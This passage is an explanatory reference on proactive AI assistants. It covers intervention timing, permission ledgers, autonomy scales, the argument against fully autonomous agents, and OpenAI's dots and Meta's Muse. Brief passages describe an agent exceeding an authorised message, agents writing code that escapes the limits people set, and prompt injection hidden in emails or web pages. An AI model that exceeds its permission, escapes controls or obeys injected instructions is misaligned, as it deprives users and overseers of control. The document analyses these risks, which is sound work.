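It is less clear that the formula caused the improvement. When Fu and colleagues tested thresholds without the rest of the system, a fixed cut-off of 0.5 scored an F1 of 80.74%. The threshold that varied with need scored 70.29%, and one that used only the two costs scored 46.83%. They attribute this to poorly calibrated estimates of need. Qwen3-8B already had 73% precision before training, so the newer base model probably accounts for most of the reduction in false alarms compared with Lu and colleagues' older models. Training mainly raised recall, which started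 at 74%.

### Waiting, asking and permission

Horvitz's basic calculation covers a single moment, with no later chance to step in. Tang and colleagues, whose narrow definition of proactivity excludes preset rules, describe a repeated decision. At each step the system can stay silent, ask a question, assist (with information, a suggestion or a draft that the user can reject) or act on the outside world. It can't observe the user's goals, needs or workload directly, so it estimates probabilities for them and updates these as events and replies arrive. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process. Tang and colleagues use it to analyse systems and don't assume that existing products solve it.

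In this model, staying silent has value because the assistant can still speak later. Suppose there is a 0.30 probability that the owner wants to pay the merchant, and the merchant's delivery note, arriving at noon, will show whether the owner does. Suggesting payment now is worth an average of 0.5 points. Waiting, and then suggesting payment only if the owner wants it, is worth an average of 0.30 × 4, or 1.2 points. The assistant should therefore wait, provided that nothing is lost by waiting until noon.

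A question is useful only if the answer could change what the assistant does. Suppose the assistant is allowed to pay, the probability is 0.80, and one question would settle the matter. Without asking, its best option is to make a suggestion, worth 3 points. With the answer, it pays in eight cases out of ten and does nothing in the others, for an average of 4.8 points. The question is therefore worth asking if it takes up less than 1.8 points of the owner's attention. At a probability of 0.97, the same question is worth only about 0.4 points, because the assistant would almost certainly pay anyway.

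This calculation assumes that the assistant has permission to pay. Tang and colleagues record permissions separately from the calculation, in a ledger that lists what the system may act on, for what purpose, by which actions and until when. Only a verified grant, change or withdrawal of permission can alter the ledger. The system first rules out every action that the ledger does not allow, then any whose chance of causing a severe loss is above a set limit. It then compares the values of the remaining actions.

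The assistant should check permission before weighing benefits against drawbacks, because a large enough benefit can outweigh any drawback but should not make up for missing permission. If the ledger contains no permission to pay the merchant, the assistant may not pay, even at a probability of 0.99. It may still suggest the payment or ask for permission.

Tang and colleagues also show that a fixed threshold on the probability of need works only under certain conditions. If the options are in a suitable order, like the three in the invoice example, the best choice moves steadily from silence towards action as that probability rises. But two situations with the same probability of need can call for different decisions if the assistant has a good suggestion in one and a poor one in the other.

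Learning the probabilities from experience is also difficult. The system gets feedback when a user rejects a suggestion, but when it makes no suggestion, it usually gets no information about whether the user needed help. A system that learns only from accepted suggestions will tend to step in when people say yes easily.

### Does the decision need a language model?

The system makes a new estimate each time it checks whether to step in. A demonstration program from Lu and colleagues checks every 15 seconds by default, or 240 times an hour, and each check requires a full run of the model even if the system stays silent. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares nine designs for the part of the system that makes this decision, all trained on Lu and colleagues' data.

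| Design | How it decides | Delay on a server (ms) | Delay on a laptop (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rule" | Looks up how often the event's verb went with help in the training data | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| Logistic regression | Weighs 65 simple features, such as the application in use | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Boosted decision trees | Uses the same 65 features | 7.29 | 5.73 |
| Frozen text encoder | Converts the last five events into numbers for a small classifier | 6.59 | 11.95 |
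| Fine-tuned text encoder | Does the same, with further training of the encoder | 6.86 | 11.06 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | A small language model answers yes or no | 40.4 | 162.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | A larger language model answers yes or no | 78.6 | 1,156.8 |
| Proactive-Qwen3-0.6B | A small language model writes a suggestion, and a blank one counts as no | 3,927 | 11,966 |
| Graph model | Links events to the files, applications and pages they involve | 11.13 | 13.99 |

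The graph model's advantage is that it doesn't have to infer from text that several events concern the same thing. If someone edits one script five times, the graph links five events to a single file. The model passes information along these links three times, then outputs the probability that help is warranted and a relevance score for each file, page or application. It has 1.16 million trainable parameters plus a ready-made text encoder with 109 million, still far fewer than Qwen3-8B's 8 billion.

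People had annotated the test events with the responses they would accept, and Liu and colleagues used these annotations to set three tests. The "must-fire" test measures whether a design can pick out the events that required a suggestion, about 24% of the total. The "can-skip" test measures whether it can pick out the roughly 51% where silence was acceptable. The "must-skip" test concerns the roughly 14% where no suggestion was acceptable.

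The measure in each case is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a design gives a higher score to a randomly chosen event that should score high than to a randomly chosen event that should score low. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it measures how well a design ranks events, not whether its cut-off is sensible.

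| Design | Must-fire AUC | Must-skip AUC |
|---|---|---|
| "Rule" | 0.585 | 0.496 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.668 | 0.504 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.644 | 0.597 |
| Proactive-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.505 | 0.485 |
| Graph model | 0.738 | 0.639 |

The graph model also scored highest on the can-skip test, with 0.658 against 0.618 for Qwen3-8B and 0.581 for the "rule". Logistic regression and the decision trees did no better than guessing on the must-skip test. The worst language-model design wrote a suggestion before deciding. It did little better than guessing on all three tests and took 12 seconds per event on a laptop, which would keep the laptop busy for most of each 15-second interval.

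The "rule" in this comparison is a table of verbs, such as "opened" or "searched", and how often each one coincided with a need for help in the training data. It differs from the rules in the previous section because no user wrote it and it doesn't reflect anyone's wishes. The joinery's day-fourteen reminder, by contrast, involves no prediction, because the owner has already decided that day fourteen is the right time. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model chooses its moments better than rules that people write for themselves.

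The result also calls for caution because an AUC of 0.738 still means ranking about one pair in four wrongly, and because the language models in the comparison were small. Larger models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, appear only in a different experiment, where they either decided when to speak or let the graph model decide and supply the relevant files and pages. All 14 models in that experiment did better with the graph model, by an average of 12.7 F1 points, but GPT-5.4 gained only 2.8.

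Better timing accounts for a small part of this gain. When Liu and colleagues kept the list of relevant items but had the language model make a suggestion at every event, the average F1 fell by only 3.2 points. Replacing the list with random items lowered the F1 by 8.6 points. Knowing what the user was working on seems to have mattered more than timing, at least by this judge's scores.

Scores on this benchmark are also hard to compare across papers. Liu and colleagues report a precision of 15% for Qwen3-8B without their additions, while Fu and colleagues report 73% for the same model with a different judge. A gap that large reflects the prompts and judges more than the model.

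### Reasoning before deciding

Tang, Tang and colleagues' *ProAgentBench* (2026), a test built from real computer use, suggests that thinking first does not reliably make a model interrupt less. Three of its authors also worked on the decision model with the permission ledger. The team recorded more than 500 hours of work by volunteers, mostly students, taking a screenshot every second. The recordings contain 28,528 events, compared with 6,790 in Lu and colleagues' data. The volunteer was using an AI assistant in about a quarter of these events, which the benchmark treats as the moments when help was needed. A model is given the previous five minutes and must predict whether the user needs help now, and with what.

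The team chose the other test moments to resemble these, which makes the task hard. Judging by the published figures, the two kinds were about equally common, so always answering yes would earn an F1 of about 67%. Without explicit reasoning, the six models in the main comparison scored between 66% and 70%. The most accurate, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right 64.4% of the time.

The researchers then told the models to describe what the user is doing, consider possible problems, and only then decide whether to step in. The table gives the share of each model's interventions that were false alarms and the share of needed help that it missed, both calculated from the published precision and recall.

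| Model | False alarms, without → with reasoning | Missed help, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 47% → 44% | 4% → 1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 45% → 40% | 7% → 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39% → 39% | 19% → 13% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 48% → 45% | 3% → 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% → 50% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49% → 67% | 6% → 83% |

Reasoning made false alarms slightly less common for three of the larger models and more common for the two small ones. Mainly, it changed how often models stepped in, with some doing so more and others less. With reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B went from stepping in at roughly nine moments in ten to about one in four, and two-thirds of its remaining interventions were wrong. In one example, a user was browsing with several tabs open. The model correctly offered no help when it answered directly, but when it reasoned first, it wrongly inferred that the user was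 overloaded with information and might want the pages compared.

The small changes for the larger models may not mean much. DeepSeek's reported accuracy fell by three points while its precision and recall both rose, which can't happen if all the figures were calculated from the same moments. The delay from reasoning is easier to establish. Several models took 13 to 22 seconds when reasoning, while most direct answers came within five, and an assistant that takes 20 seconds may well step in too late.

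Examples of real behaviour helped much more. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 741 real cases cut its false alarms from 45% to 29% of interventions and raised its accuracy from 57% to 74%. The same number of synthetic cases raised its accuracy only to 62%. The models tested are well behind current ones, so newer models might gain more from reasoning. The benchmark also can't show whether an interruption would have been welcome, because someone who opens a chatbot wants help at that moment but may not have wanted an assistant to offer it a minute earlier.

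### Too early and too much

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human judges to evaluate newer models. Its 400 scenarios are built around 50 fictional people with email, calendars, chats, contacts and wallets. In each scenario, something is missing, stuck, at risk or worth taking advantage of. The model sees events up to a certain point and can search the person's files and database as often as it likes. It then takes one action or none. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models, with one verdict for each response.

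Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 72.88% of its responses acceptable, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 69.75%. The best open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reached 56.63%. Of the 3,575 responses that annotators rejected, 61.20% came too early or went too far. Premature help was almost three times as common as late help. The scenario design may explain part of this imbalance, since every scenario had to include a point at which stepping in would be premature, and the scenarios were not meant to reflect how often such points occur in real life.

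The two best models also stayed silent most often, in about 30% of cases, while most of the others did so in 5% or fewer. Pei and colleagues compared Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 623 identical moments. Pro stepped in 29 percentage points more often, which gained it 6 points in acceptable interventions but lost it 21 points in acceptable silence. Staying silent often is not enough, though, since Qwen3.5-9B did so in 21% of cases and annotators accepted only 41.5% of its responses.

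HALO did not compare models with and without reasoning, but it did record how much they reasoned, which was not closely related to quality. Claude Opus 5.5 used about a quarter as many reasoning tokens as Gemini 3.8 Flash and scored almost as well. Looking things up had a stronger association with quality. Annotators accepted 59% of reminders when the model had read something relevant in the files or database, and 41% when it hadn't. The gap was about 9 points in a comparison of reminders from the same moments that also adjusted for differences between models. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense that an assistant that has checked the delivery note will give better advice about the merchant's bill.

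The judgements also support the argument about depth. Among rejected interventions that came at the right time, 53% of reminders offered too little help, while 76% of actions with outside effects went too far. In one scenario, the person had authorised a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 had also found the restriction, but added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, which the annotator judged excessive. Both models chose the right moment and the right kind of action, but only Qwen3.8-27B kept to the limit of the permission, which a better estimate of need would not have revealed.

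### Triggers learned from habits

A system can also use a person's habits to learn when to offer help. In *PersonalAlign*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used two months of phone records from 91 people. Their system groups similar requests and checks whether they recur often, at about the same time and in the same kind of place. If the pattern is steady enough, it stores the habit with its usual time and setting. When that time and setting next occur, the language model receives the stored habit as a reason to offer help.

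Lyu and colleagues measured false alarms by counting how often the system spoke in 100 situations where the person needed nothing. This is a stricter test than the share of suggestions that turn out wrong, because it covers only situations where the system should have stayed silent. With recent records alone, GPT-5.1 spoke in 62 of the 100. With the learned habits, it spoke in 49 and caught slightly more of the real routines, 81% instead of 78%. When the researchers removed the check for a steady time and place, false alarms rose to nearly 70. Speaking unnecessarily half the time is still poor, but four of the other five models tested did so in at least 94 situations without the learned habits.

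At the joinery, such a system might notice that the owner pays the timber merchant on Friday afternoons and offer to prepare the payment each Friday. This looks much like a rule, with a time, a condition and an action, except that the owner never wrote it. The system needs enough history to learn from, so it would be of little use in its first weeks. It could also keep suggesting Friday payments for a while after the owner switched to paying monthly. But a stored habit is about as easy to read as a written rule, so a product could show it to the owner and let them correct or delete it. This is much harder to do with a probability that a model produces afresh each time.

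## What makes a system fully agentic

A program's control flow is the order in which its steps run. In ordinary software, a person decides this order in advance, including every branch. In an agentic system, a language model decides some of it during the run, whether a rule, a stored habit or a model's own judgement started the run. Writers tend to call a system "fully agentic" or "fully autonomous" when people have hardly any decisions left to make, but they disagree about which decisions count.

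### Five levels of control

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale based on control flow and illustrates each level with a line of code. The paper comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

| Level | What the model's output does | Code pattern | Who controls what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Appears as text and changes nothing in the program | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` | People control everything |
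| Router | Selects a branch | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | People decide how functions work; the system decides when they run |
| Tool call | Selects a function and the values to give it | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | People decide what the functions do; the system decides how they run |
| Multi-step agent | Determines the next step and whether to continue | `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | People decide which functions exist; the system decides which to run, when and how |
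| Fully autonomous agent | Becomes new code, which then runs | `create_code(user_request); execute()` | The system controls everything |

In version B of the invoice assistant, the model is a simple processor because the program saves its letter to the drafts folder regardless of the content. Suppose the owner has the program first ask the model whether the customer has complained, and set the invoice aside if so. The model is now also a router, because its answer determines which of two human-written branches the program follows. If it could choose between a reminder and a credit note and fill in the amount, it would be making a tool call.

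Version C is a multi-step agent. It would reach the top level if, for example, it could write and run a small program to read the bank's spreadsheet when it found that it had no tool for doing so.

The "when" in this scale refers to a moment within a run. None of the levels depends on what starts the run, and even the code for a fully autonomous agent begins with a user's request. Mitchell and colleagues treat proactivity as a separate feature that an agent can have to varying degrees. Versions C, D and E are therefore all multi-step agents on this scale, even though C waits for a rule and D and E don't.

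### Fixed workflows and agent loops

Once the model controls the next step, nobody can list all the steps in advance. Anthropic drew a line at about this point in *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from December 2024. It used "workflow" for a system in which models and tools follow paths that a programmer has written, and "agent" for one in which the model directs the process. The joinery could handle an overdue invoice either way:

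```
FIXED WORKFLOW
look for a payment in the bank records
if there is one: stop
fetch the customer's emails from the last 30 days
ask the model: do these contain a complaint?
if yes: ask the model to write an apology
if no:  ask the model to write a reminder
show the letter to the owner

AGENT LOOP
give the model the invoice and a list of tools
while the model's output names a tool:
    run the tool and give the model the result
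show the model's final output to the owner
```

The workflow calls the model at most twice and has only three possible paths, so the owner can test each of them. But it will miss a complaint that is 40 days old or came from the customer's work address. A model in the loop can widen the search if the first one finds nothing. It can also search the wrong folder, read far more of the firm's mail than it needs, or stop too soon.

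A program can contain a loop without being an agent. Kapoor and colleagues tested a simple program that asked a model to write code and ran the code against example tests. If the code failed, the program asked again, up to five times. The test results and a counter, not the model, determined whether the program continued.

One variant of this program made the model's output more random with each attempt. It was about as accurate as the best of three more complex agent designs on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Two of those designs cost over 50% more to run, and the third cost over 50 times as much. These were 2024 models on small problems, and Kapoor and colleagues think planning and reflection might help more on harder ones. Still, if a task has a reliable test of success, it seems sensible to try a fixed program first.

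### One run of version C

The invoice for the table with the cracked top, which the owner had agreed to replace before payment, shows how many decisions a loop can hand to the model. Suppose the rule in version C tells the model to find out why the customer hasn't paid and propose a response. A run might go like this:

| Step | What happens | Who made the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At 09:00 the invoice is 14 days overdue and unpaid, so the run starts | The rule |
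| 2 | A search of the bank records for the customer's name finds nothing | The model chose to check the bank first, and what to search for |
| 3 | A search for the exact amount also finds nothing | The model chose to allow for a payment under another name |
| 4 | A search of the correspondence finds the customer's photograph of the crack | The model chose to look for a reason before drafting anything |
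| 5 | The owner's reply, further down the thread, promises a new top | The model chose to read on |
| 6 | A search for a later message about delivery finds none | The model chose to check whether the promise was still open |
| 7 | An apology, with no request for payment, goes into the drafts folder | The model chose an apology over a reminder or a credit note, and wrote it |
| 8 | The run ends with a short explanation for the owner | The model chose to stop |
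| 9 | The apology goes out | The owner approved it |

For the bookcase customer, who had simply forgotten to pay, the same rule and the same model might need only half as many steps.

Approval protects the owner against some mistakes in a run like this better than others. A rude letter would be easy to spot. But if the model had stopped searching after step 3, it would probably have drafted a polite reminder, and a busy owner might have approved it without remembering the cracked top. The owner would be more likely to catch this mistake if the explanation listed what the model had and hadn't checked.

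### Four tests of full autonomy

Version C isn't fully agentic as this reference uses the term, because it needs approval before anything leaves the firm. Other sources define the term differently.

At the top level of the Hugging Face scale, a system must write and run code, but Mitchell and colleagues define this test in two ways. Their table requires only that the model create and execute new code. Their introduction adds that it must be able to do so "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent confined to a sealed-off computer meets the table's definition but arguably not the introduction's.

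**Having no channel for user input.** At the highest of the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe, the user can only observe.

Philosophers often reserve "autonomy" for the ability to choose one's own goals, a much stronger requirement. Mitchell and colleagues cite the philosopher Totschnig for the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-like abilities, would be fully autonomous if anyone built it.

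One test of a fully agentic system is whether it **starts its own work**. Microsoft's "fully autonomous" agents pass this test because they start when an event occurs. A stricter test would require the system itself to decide that there was something to do.

Three systems that have already come up show how the tests come apart.

| System | Writes and runs code? | No channel for user input? | Sets its own goals? | Starts its own work? |
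|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, started by a user's message | Yes | No | No | No |
| Microsoft's help-desk agent | No | Nearly, since its instructions tell it not to wait for input | No | On an event that a person chose |
| Version E | No | Only if the owner has no way to step in | No, only the steps towards getting bills paid | Yes |

The help-desk agent comes closest to operating without user involvement, although it does little except acknowledge tickets. Codex can write and run new programs, but only after someone sends it a message. A claim that fully autonomous agents are useful or dangerous could therefore be true of one of these systems and false of another.

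### The argument against building them

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Each step up the scale transfers some control from people to the system.
2. The underlying language models make mistakes and behave inconsistently, and their errors can compound over many steps.
3. The risks to people therefore grow as people give up control.
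4. An agent that can create and run any code it likes may be able to override the limits that people set.
5. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these risks.

They conclude that developers should build semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

The third premise is based on a review of product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, which the team sorted under 14 values. They judge that greater autonomy increases the risk for nine of these values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and security. They find that it can bring both benefits and risks for the other five, such as efficiency and the relevance of results.

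The team did not measure how much harm systems cause at each level, so this is an organised set of judgements. The general trend is plausible, but a system's level may matter less than what it has access to. One of their own examples is an agent that could drain the bank account it is connected to, which a single tool call could do. Version E can't write code, but it could do the joinery far more damage than a coding agent on a computer with no network connection could.

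The fourth premise is the main reason for ruling out the top level, when the lower levels call only for caution. Mitchell and colleagues point out that below the top level, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might create a way to reach them that no developer foresaw.

One reply is that the block can be outside the software that the agent can change. If the agent's computer isn't connected to a network, no program the agent writes will connect it. However, most useful agents need some connection, and any barrier may have flaws. The phrase "beyond predefined constraints" partly allows for this reply, but it also narrows the conclusion considerably, because the argument then applies only to agents whose code can escape every outer limit.

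The fifth premise seems the weakest, at least if writing and running code is enough for full autonomy. A system that can run its own code can discover when the code fails and try again. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, an earlier system for programming contests, which solved almost no problems with a single attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. Mitchell and colleagues could correctly answer that this benefit doesn't require escaping any constraints, but then their objection doesn't apply to most coding agents.

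They also respond to published defences of full autonomy. Some researchers have argued that complete agents would help us understand human intelligence, or that strong AI could make up for human error and irrationality. Supporters of AGI expect it to help with problems such as hunger and climate change and to bring large economic gains. If AGI has to be fully autonomous, banning full autonomy would also rule out those benefits.

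Mitchell and colleagues reply that any AGI should remain under some human control. This answers the point about hunger and climate change well, because a system could design a better crop and leave people to decide whether to plant it. It is a weaker answer to Totschnig, because if general intelligence requires full autonomy, a controlled version can't be built, and their argument becomes an argument against AGI.

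Their counterexample on human error is from 1980, when computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and found that the alarm was false. The incident is a strong argument for having a person confirm any action that can't be undone. But the warning computers were not writing code or choosing their own steps, so the example supports human confirmation at every level of the scale and is little evidence about the top level in particular.

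### Dots and Muse

Mitchell and colleagues noted in early 2025 that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that could make purchases autonomously, because of the risk to users' bank accounts. Two large companies have since released personal agents that can make purchases with the user's approval.

OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. A dot runs on the GPT-6 Astra model, has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch announcement. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems among its tasks. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan worldwide (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

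Several things can set a dot to work. The user can give it a goal, which it will keep working toward between conversations (OpenAI, *Getting started with your dot*). The user can also give it a standing assignment, such as watching an internet bill, where the dot might flag a price rise and look for a better deal (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Dots can run scheduled checks too (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*).

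A dot takes the initiative most clearly in what OpenAI calls proactive research. When the user isn't working with it, the dot reads through the connected apps and looks for ways to help. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026), who describes herself as one of the biggest sceptics of such agents, set up a dot and gave it no further instructions. It began sending her notifications about things it had noticed, and she found them impressive.

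One early example closely resembles the joinery's problem. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes OpenAI's account of a tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication. The dot prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. It took the initiative, as in version D, but did more than make a suggestion. Stories like this don't show how often a dot's ideas are unwelcome, and unwelcome ideas were the main weakness of the models in the previous section.

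During background research, a dot can only read. KBY Technologies' *ChatGPT’s Dots Reach Plus and the UK* summarises OpenAI's rules, under which a dot in this mode can't send email, change anything in the user's apps, or control the user's computer or browser. If the dot misjudges what the user needs, the worst result should therefore be a useless notification.

The read-only limit protects less completely against prompt injection, a risk OpenAI acknowledges, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in an email or web page. A dot that reads a hidden instruction in the background can't act on it then, but the instruction might still influence what the dot proposes or does later, when it is allowed to do more.

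Outside background research, users choose what their dot may do on its own. For example, they can tell it to draft emails but always check with them before sending. Purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature need the user's approval. According to KBY Technologies, the dot hands control back to the user for sensitive steps such as changing a password or moving money. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts. Users can follow the dot's work in an activity view and stop or redirect it.

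Dots have mixed results on the four tests. OpenAI advertises that a dot can write and test code, so it is a fully autonomous agent by the wording of the Hugging Face table. It also starts some of its own work, but the user sets its broad goals and can interrupt it at any time. Being fully agentic, as the term is used here, requires acting without approval, so whether a dot qualifies depends on the task and on what the user has allowed.

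Meta launched Muse for adults in the United States on 8 September 2026, three weeks before dots. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as an agent that "books, buys and negotiates" for its user. The user makes a request, and Muse works out a plan and goes ahead once the user authorises it (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*). It can also pursue long-term goals while the user is offline and change its approach as circumstances change (Foroudian, 2026, *Meta Muse*).

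These accounts mostly show Muse continuing work that a user gave it. Muse has a lot of freedom in choosing the steps, but this is weaker evidence of initiative than a dot noticing a forgotten invoice.

| | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the work | A message, a goal, a standing assignment, a scheduled check, or the dot's own background research | A request or a long-term goal |
| What it can do without asking | Read connected apps and report what it finds, plus whatever else the user has allowed | Plan, and continue authorised work in the background |
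| What needs the user | Purchases, password changes and moving money, plus whatever else the user wants to check | Sensitive actions such as sending emails and making purchases |

Muse runs on a separate virtual machine for each user, and Meta stores login details where the agent can't see them directly. A second system, Sentinel, controls Muse's access to the internet and requires the user's approval for sensitive actions. The limits therefore don't depend only on Muse following its instructions. But Schenck describes Sentinel as an agent too, so it may make its own mistakes about which actions the user has approved.

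## How scales of autonomy are built

A scale of autonomy sorts systems into an ordered list of levels, usually five or six and sometimes ten. Engineers drew up the best-known early scale in the 1970s for remote-controlled machines, and researchers have since made others for cars and AI agents. The scales look alike, but two of them can place the same assistant at opposite ends, because their authors have answered four questions differently:

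1. What does the scale grade?
2. What gets the grade: a whole system, one task, or a single action?
3. Where does one level end and the next begin?
4. How does anyone find out which level a real system is at?

The first question causes the most confusion. The Hugging Face scale grades how much of a program's control flow the model decides. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) sorts several other scales by whether they grade an agent's tasks, its role, or the role left to the user. Some scales grade ability. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) lists one from METR, a group that tests AI models, which runs from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of a week or a month. That scale doesn't measure how closely anyone supervises the agent.

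### Ten levels for undersea robots

The classic list comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Nobody could yet build a fully autonomous robot for this work, so the practical option was to add modest computer help and leave the higher-level planning to people. That raised the question of how to divide each job between person and computer.

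The table paraphrases their ten levels and applies them to the joinery's bill from its timber merchant.

| Level | Who does what | The timber bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to handing the job over to be carried out | The owner picks the bill, the amount and the day |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | It lists the bills the firm could pay today |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option | It lists them and recommends the timber bill |
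| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take | It fills in the timber payment, and the owner sends it or doesn't |
| 5 | The computer acts if the person approves | It pays once the owner clicks "yes" |
| 6 | The computer tells the person in time to stop it | It announces at nine that it will pay at noon |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports it | It pays and sends the owner a receipt |
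| 8 | The computer reports only if asked | It pays, and the owner has to ask |
| 9 | The computer reports if it decides the person should know | It pays and judges whether to mention it |
| 10 | The computer also decides whether the job should be done at all | It judges whether to pay, and whether to mention it |

The list grades several things in turn: who narrows down the options (levels 2 to 4), permission (levels 5 and 6), and reporting (levels 7 to 9). The biggest practical change is probably between levels 5 and 6, because silence blocks an action at level 5 and allows it at level 6. If the owner spends the whole morning at the saw and sees no messages, the bill stays unpaid at level 5 but is paid by lunchtime at level 6.

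Level 10 is the only level at which the computer decides whether there is anything to do. The better-known 2000 version of the list drops this explicit reference to initiative and describes the top level as a computer that decides everything and ignores the human.

### A separate grade for each function

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) revised Sheridan's scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They kept the ten levels for decisions and actions but split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function gets its own grade, from low to high.

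Suppose the joinery's software collects every bank transaction and email automatically, roughly forecasts who will pay late, leaves the choice of response entirely to the owner, and sends whatever letter the owner picks. Its autonomy would be high for collecting information, middling for analysing it, low for choosing a response and high for carrying it out. A single overall score would hide these differences.

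Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model to help designers choose what to automate, and they warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An owner who no longer opens the post, for example, has the new task of checking how the software filed it. The researchers therefore wanted designers to consider first how a proposed division of work would affect people, including their workload, skills and awareness of what is going on, and then the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

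An experiment from the year before suggests why the separate grades are useful. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested various divisions of work on 30 people in a simulated control task, and made the automation fail from time to time. While the automation worked, people did best when the computer carried out the actions. After a failure, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. Having the person and the computer draw up options together gave worse results than leaving that job to either one. The results depended on which function the computer took over. Intermediate levels were not reliably a good choice, though some researchers had hoped they would keep operators involved and so make them better at coping with failures.

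### Driving levels and the duty to take over

The most influential levels today are those for driving automation, from the engineering body SAE International. According to Cihon and colleagues, they depend on which driving tasks the system performs, what conditions it can operate in, and who takes over when something goes wrong (the fallback).

| Level | Who drives | Who takes over if something goes wrong | Where it works |
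|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person | The person | Wherever the person can drive |
| 1 | The person, with help from the system on steering or speed | The person | Limited conditions |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed while the person supervises | The person | Limited conditions |
| 3 | The system | The person, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
| 4 | The system | The system | Limited conditions |
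| 5 | The system | The system | Everywhere a person could drive |

A car at level 3 and a car at level 4 may behave identically on an uneventful trip, but only the level 3 car needs somebody in it who is ready to drive. This is a good place to divide the levels because a person who knows the car's level knows whether they can safely do things like fall asleep.

A higher level doesn't necessarily mean a more capable machine. A shuttle that circles one campus at walking pace, with no driver to fall back on, can be at level 4, while a car that handles long stretches of motorway may be at level 3. Levels also apply to individual features rather than whole cars, so one car can have a motorway feature at level 2 and a parking feature at level 4. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. According to the standard, no set of tests could conclusively verify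 that level.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have adapted these levels to AI agents, and Lassiter and Bent reproduce their version. At level 4, the agent performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and a person oversees it in the rest. The idea of a fallback fits agents less well than it fits cars. A car in trouble can usually pull over, but an agent that has offered a customer instalments and is waiting for a reply has no equally obvious way to stop safely.

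### Two scales that grade the AI

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades the role an AI system plays alongside a person. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) grades how far an agent can make decisions independently of its human teammate. Both scales run from 0 to 5.

| Level | Morris and colleagues | Mirsky |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI, such as a sketch in pencil | No autonomy: a factory arm repeats its motions even when the part is missing |
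| 1 | Tool: the person controls the task and automates small pieces, such as reading a sign with a translation app | Support: a grammar checker suggests corrections and the user decides |
| 2 | Consultant: the AI does something substantial, but only when a person calls on it, such as summarising documents | Occasional autonomy: a robot vacuum cleans by itself but needs help with new obstacles |
| 3 | Collaborator: the person and the AI co-ordinate as equals, as in training with a chess program | Limited autonomy: a surgical robot stitches a wound but calls the surgeon for unexpected bleeding |
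| 4 | Expert: the AI drives the work and the person gives guidance or does parts of it | Full autonomy under constraints: a warehouse robot works inside a fence, and supervisors can override it |
| 5 | Agent: the AI is fully autonomous | Full autonomy: a digital agronomist plans and runs a farm's planting and harvesting without oversight |

Morris and colleagues connect these roles to a second scale, which measures how capable and general a system is. Greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but people still choose which level to use. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, someone learning to drive will need one that doesn't. In 2023, Morris and colleagues listed autonomous personal assistants as not yet unlocked.

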